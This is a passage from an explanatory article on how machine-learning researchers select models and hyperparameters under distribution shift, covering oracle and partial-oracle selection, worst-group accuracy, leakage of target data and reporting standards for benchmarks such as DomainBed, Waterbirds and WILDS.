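Selecting by overall test accuracy leads to weight 12, which scores 4.2 points higher than weight 5. The extra gain comes entirely from yes/no and number questions, where reversing the common training answers raises accuracy, much as the colored-digit models learned to use color backwards. On the other questions, which are much harder to guess, accuracy is 1.8 points lower than at weight 5, and on familiar data it is 5.0 points lower. The 2.0-point gain on the other questions at weight 5 may reflect a real improvement, although that weight was also chosen on the test split.

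Researchers usually checked for lost accuracy on familiar data by retraining their method on VQA v2, the original dataset, whose answers are more balanced. This check understated the loss. The network with a penalty weight of 12 scored only 2.7 points below the one without a penalty on VQA v2, but 10.5 points below it on held-out VQA-CP training data.

### The partial oracle in spurious-correlation research

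Benchmarks for spurious correlations usually contain the same groups in training and testing, but score a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any group. In Waterbirds, models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. Most training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

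Many methods use background labels only in validation, to select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. This is a partial oracle because the researcher knows which feature is misleading and has a label for it on every validation image, but doesn't see the test labels.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Just Train Twice*. Their method, JTT, trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second network with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. Since the first network tends to rely on the background, its mistakes include many birds in unusual places. The researcher must choose how long to train the first network and how much weight to add.

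The table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy when tuned by average or by worst-group validation accuracy. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair color correlates with gender. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss, and LfF gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
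|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. When both methods are tuned with group labels, JTT beats ERM by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA. The comparison of tuning rules leaves out ERM, so it does not show whether JTT would still beat ERM if both were tuned without group labels.

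A small labeled set can be enough for tuning. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, a tenth of the original set, but only 76.0% with about 60.

### Selecting without group labels

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model predicts least well, is a better one and needs only class labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, suggests using it for selection. For Waterbirds, it is the lower of the accuracies on waterbirds and landbirds, calculated without using background labels.

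On six of the datasets, using worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points lower on average than using an oracle that maximizes worst-group accuracy. Using overall accuracy gave results 15.0 points lower than the oracle on average. Across the full benchmark, replacing group labels in validation with worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2% on average.

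Their results also suggest that JTT's advantage depends on group labels. With no group labels in training or validation, JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds to ERM's 69.1%, and 48.3% on CelebA to ERM's 57.6%. Over all 12 datasets, the two methods were nearly tied, at 60.1% and 59.9%. The setup differed from that of Liu and colleagues, so the missing labels may not explain the whole change. Other methods still outperformed ERM, including DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer and averaged 66.2%.

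Selecting models by worst-class accuracy works when the neglected group makes up a noticeable part of a class that the model predicts poorly. In CelebA, for example, the smallest group is blond men, and blond people are the rarer class. On the colored digits, this method would still select the color model, because it beats the shape model by about the same margin on both classes of source data.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set and 89.3% without them. The paper limits this finding to validation data that are representative of the test data. The version without group labels used average accuracy for selection, so even that rule may work with a more representative validation set.

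*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses no group labels at any stage. The method slightly alters each training image and checks whether the trained network's prediction changes, which happens far more often for images that do not fit the spurious correlation. Rebalancing the training data with these images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The remaining 5.0-point difference reflects the value of knowing the groups in training, not in model selection.

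Group labels remain common in validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects checkpoints by worst-group accuracy for every method, including those designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally but makes every score a partial-oracle result. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists methods that use group labels only in validation separately from those that use none. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy where group labels are missing.

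Even correct group labels can lead to a poor choice if the validation set has too few examples of the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case on CelebA in which the researchers used validation data to choose the network layer at which to apply a correction. Layer 1 did best in validation, but layer 6 did best on the test data. The study attributes this to the small number of rare-group examples in the validation set.

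### What the user would have at deployment

Whether a selection rule is honest depends on the information its intended user would have.

| Situation | What the user has | Selection the user could carry out | Selection that needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation without target labels | Labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs | A validator fixed in advance | Target accuracy, or the best validator for each target |
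| Adaptation with a few target labels | The same, plus a small labeled target sample | Accuracy on that sample | Accuracy on a fully labeled target set |
| Question answering with unknown answer frequencies | Labeled training questions | Accuracy on held-out training questions | Accuracy on the test split |
| Known spurious feature | Validation examples from every group, with the feature labeled | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the test groups |
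| Unknown spurious feature | Class labels only | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |

Selecting a model by worst-group accuracy is legitimate when its users already know the spurious correlation, but is a partial oracle when they don't. For example, a hospital that knows its staff X-ray the sickest patients with a portable machine can record the machine used for each validation image and check that the model also works on healthy patients X-rayed with the portable machine. A hospital that has not noticed the pattern cannot do this, even if the labels are easy to obtain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users of JTT must already know the spurious correlation, and that this may be difficult in practice.

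The same applies to knowledge of how the data will change. If a user really knew that common answers would become rare, it would be legitimate to use that knowledge, but the baseline should then have it too. On VQA-CP's yes/no questions, a program that used this knowledge to guess at random beat every published method in the comparison.

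## How to report selection and keep target data out of tuning

Readers can judge a result only if the paper names its selection rule, whichever rule suits the intended user. In their second recommendation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers who publish oracle results to label them as such and to specify a policy that limits access to the target domain. The label and the policy take only a few sentences to write. A labeled score still contains target information, but readers know to compare it only with other oracle scores.

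The access policy shows which oracle scores are comparable. *Moment Alignment* (2025), a paper on matching gradients and curvature across domains, tried five hyperparameter settings per method instead of DomainBed's 20 because time and computing resources were limited. If target accuracies are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, an oracle score chosen from five settings would be on average 1.4 points lower than one copied from a table that used 20, even for equally good methods.

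Readers need a clear description of the hyperparameter search, as well as the name of the selection method, to judge a comparison. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) states that it chose hyperparameters with the oracle and used source validation to decide when to stop training. But it describes the search both as 20 random trials and as a grid over predefined values, so readers can't tell how many target queries each method received.

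### The minimum report

The next table shows a completed minimum report for the invented sketch example, now with 20 settings per method. The ± figures are standard errors over three repetitions.

| Item | New method | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Highest accuracy on a held-out 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons | Same |
| Candidate pool | 20 random settings, one run each | Same |
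| Search range | DomainBed's defaults, plus a penalty weight from 0.1 to 1,000 | DomainBed's defaults |
| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint, after 5,000 steps | Same |
| Target queries for honest selection | 0 | 0 |
| Target queries for oracle selection | 20 per repetition, on 786 sketches | Same |
| Target scores seen before the search | 12, while choosing the augmentation | None, but uses the same augmentation |
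| Source validation accuracy of the honest choice (%) | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Target accuracy, honest (%) | 71.0 ± 0.9 | 73.0 ± 0.8 |
| Target accuracy, oracle (%) | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 77.5 ± 0.6 |

The final code doesn't show how many target scores came before it, so the researcher has to keep count during the project. In this example, sketches influenced the augmentation, so even the honest scores contain some target information.

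Publishing validation accuracy takes no extra effort and can reveal an unexpected selection rule. For example, IRM's low source accuracy on the colored digits suggests that its settings were not chosen by source validation. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 computational linguistics conference, calls for the validation performance corresponding to every test result, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the bounds of each hyperparameter.

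The oracle row requires no extra training, only 20 more evaluations per repetition. Giving the baseline its own full search takes much more compute. Copying an old baseline score avoids that search, but a gain that comes from better tuning can then be mistaken for an effect of the new method. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* examined two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with domain shifts. Minor changes to the training hyperparameters improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite-image dataset FMoW.

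A paragraph can report selection as well as a table can. Napoli and Borin use a paragraph to give the training length, number of seeds, search grid and evaluation interval, and to state that they used source validation to choose both the checkpoints and the hyperparameters.

### Tuning on a development dataset

Researchers can keep target results out of development by doing their trial and error on another dataset. For example, Krueger and colleagues tuned V-REx on VLCS, crossed out the VLCS scores, and applied the same settings to PACS.

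On VLCS, the dataset used for tuning, V-REx scored 73.3%, 0.6 points above Jigsaw, an earlier method that also trains a network to solve image puzzles. On PACS, V-REx scored 71.07% and Jigsaw 71.11%. Readers who saw only the VLCS results would have credited V-REx with a lead it did not have on PACS.

Krueger and colleagues tuned on one of their simulated control tasks, in which a moving cart swings up a pole. They tried 12 combinations of penalty weight and starting time for IRM and V-REx, then used the chosen values to train a walking figure and a finger that spins an object. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on these tasks.

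There was good reason to expect the settings to transfer, because the researchers had added the same kind of spurious input to every control task. It was a copy of part of the system's state, multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. VLCS and PACS have less in common, since the domains are photo collections in VLCS and artistic styles in PACS. A penalty weight that suits one kind of shift may be too weak or too strong for another.

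Selection rules can fail to transfer too. After the final test of the shortlist rule, Zaveri compared ten rules on four image datasets, each time choosing a rule on three and applying it to the fourth. The chosen rule lost 1.86 points on VLCS and 0.25 on SVIRO relative to plain source validation, and gained about 0.2 on each of the other two. Four datasets are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a rule that looks best on several datasets can do worse than source validation on another.

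Using one setting everywhere also sacrifices some accuracy. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose one of 16 combinations by validation accuracy on PACS and used it for all datasets and network architectures. The paper acknowledges that separate tuning might have slightly improved accuracy on VLCS or TerraIncognita. Its PACS result is weaker evidence than the others, because choosing one setting for all four PACS targets presumably used labels from every PACS domain.

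### Fixing the search range in advance

A researcher who records the search range before seeing any target result cannot narrow it around settings that did well on the target. However, a wide range includes many poor settings, so this wastes training runs.

The record is more convincing if others can check its date. Zaveri fixed the shortlist rule in advance but notes that this was not a public preregistration, so readers still have to trust the documented order of events.

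Fixing the range doesn't remove what researchers already know from published target results, which may also have shaped a testbed's default range.

### Several target domains per model

Yu and colleagues recommend scoring each trained model on several target domains, which makes it harder to fit settings to the quirks of any one. For their new leaderboards, they split the six domains in each of DomainNet and NICO++ into three pairs, and tested on each pair after training on the other four domains.

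Testing on pairs of domains requires datasets with many domains and leaves fewer for training, so Yu and colleagues kept single targets for the datasets with only four. But testing on pairs needs three searches instead of six. They also trained 12 models per search instead of DomainBed's 60, and the two changes together reduced the total from 360 models per method to 36.

Their measurements showed that using multiple targets shrinks the selection gap without closing it. Researchers can still use target scores to adopt a design that helps on all the targets.

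### A sealed target, scored once

Benchmark organizers can prevent direct tuning by withholding the target labels, or at least the scores. In the final round of one challenge on Synapse, a platform for shared research projects, teams could make one valid submission a day for two weeks. They learned whether each submission ran but could not see its score or logs, so they had no accuracy to tune on. Organizers should announce in advance which submission will count, since picking each team's best would be oracle selection.

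Strict submission limits have a drawback for participants. The UNICORN challenge allowed two submissions in total to its validation sets. In *Validation - 2 submissions overall is very low*, one participant, cdancette (2025), objected that this made it hard to choose among several versions of a model and asked for a held-out set that allowed more tries. Such a set would help, but if it came from the target domain, using it to choose among versions would again be oracle selection.

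A method should be trained more than once, even if it is scored only once. When Zaveri retrained the same configuration on TerraIncognita with different seeds, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With one run per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 3.2 points if the runs were independent. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

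Several kinds of information still get through:

- If 20 equally good teams each submit once, the winner's score is still the best of 20 and probably includes some luck.
- Pretraining may have taught a network about the target. On Office-Home, training only the last layer beat training the whole network, 67.9% to 65.5%, after pretraining on labeled ImageNet photographs. After one kind of pretraining without labels, it lost by 43.4% to 57.3%. Yu and colleagues see such reversals as evidence that ImageNet labels reveal information about the target.
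- Once researchers see the result, they can no longer use that target as an untouched test. Zaveri found that the shortlist rule won five of eight comparisons when it chose a setting ranked second to eighth by source validation, but lost all six when it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth. A shorter shortlist looks attractive, but testing it fairly would require new datasets.

### Stating a leakage boundary

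Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) give a good example of explicit disclosure in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested which measurements on the original data could identify networks that lose little accuracy on corrupted or perturbed copies. They define what the main selection rules may use in a paragraph headed "Leakage boundary" and treat two other cases separately.

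| Kind of selection | Information allowed | Information excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Source-based selection | Labeled training data and clean validation labels | The clean test set and everything from the altered images |
| Selection with a substitute shift | Labeled results on one set of altered images | Results on the set held out for the final test |
| Oracle, for reference only | Results on the final test images | Nothing |

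The statement takes one paragraph and settles cases that the phrase "no target tuning" leaves open. For example, it rules out tuning on the clean test set, which someone might consider harmless because its images are unaltered.

Keeping target data out of the selection rules does not cover every decision researchers make. In their main analysis, Nakai and colleagues include only networks with a loss of at most 0.01 on the training data, and they disclose that they did not set this threshold in advance. They repeated the analysis with two other thresholds and with none, and some comparisons changed when there was no threshold. Reporting this lets readers see which conclusions depend on which networks were included.

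### What conferences and leaderboards require

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, does not specifically ask about target access in its 2026 checklist. It rejects papers without a completed checklist, which asks whether authors specified their data splits, their hyperparameters and how they chose them. Authors may answer "no" with a proper justification. They could also answer "yes" by describing the final search and omitting earlier target runs. NeurIPS also asks whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts, but not whether those attempts used target labels.

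According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), WILDS provides validation domains for choosing hyperparameters and separate target domains for the final score. Researchers can therefore tune without target data, but validation performance doesn't always predict test performance reliably. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between the two on iWildCam, the benchmark's wildlife-camera dataset.

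MillionTrees is a benchmark for detecting trees in aerial images, and its *Submissions* guidelines follow the WILDS format. They require at least three seeds and forbid using the test set for training or selection. Standard entries may use the official validation set only to choose hyperparameters, and the leaderboard marks entries that take other approaches separately. Entrants upload predictions, but the organizers can't tell from these how entrants chose the model, so they still have to trust entrants to follow the ban.

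The introduction to GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which covers graph data such as molecules, says that hyperparameters were chosen by average performance over three runs, but not which data those runs were scored on. WOODS, by contrast, names its selection rules and limits oracle queries.

A conference could close much of this gap by asking authors whether test-domain labels influenced any choice in the project and, if so, which choices, and how many test-domain scores they had seen before making them. Authors could still answer dishonestly, but they could no longer leave the matter out by accident.

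### Should papers publish oracle scores?

*Moment Alignment* puts oracle scores in the main text and source-validated scores in an appendix. It repeats Ramé and colleagues' argument that oracle selection is more realistic. *HAROOD* prioritizes source-validated scores instead.

The main danger of publishing an oracle score is that someone may copy it into another table without its label. Comparing Fishr's oracle average on DomainBed with ERM's source-validated average would suggest a gain of 4.2 points, while a like-for-like comparison gives 0.6.

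Leaving oracle scores out would prevent this mistake, but would also make a method's failures harder to diagnose. It is better to publish them, with honest scores in the main table and oracle results in a form that nobody can mistake for a method's accuracy. The selection gap in points is one such form. Nakai and colleagues use another, normalized regret, which for accuracy would be

(oracle − chosen) / (oracle − worst).

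Regret is 0 if the rule picks the best candidate and 1 if it picks the worst. With the original four sketch models, source validation has a regret of (79 − 71)/(79 − 62) = 0.47. Adding a useless model with 30% accuracy would lower this to 0.16 without improving the choice, so a paper that reports regret should also give the gap in points.
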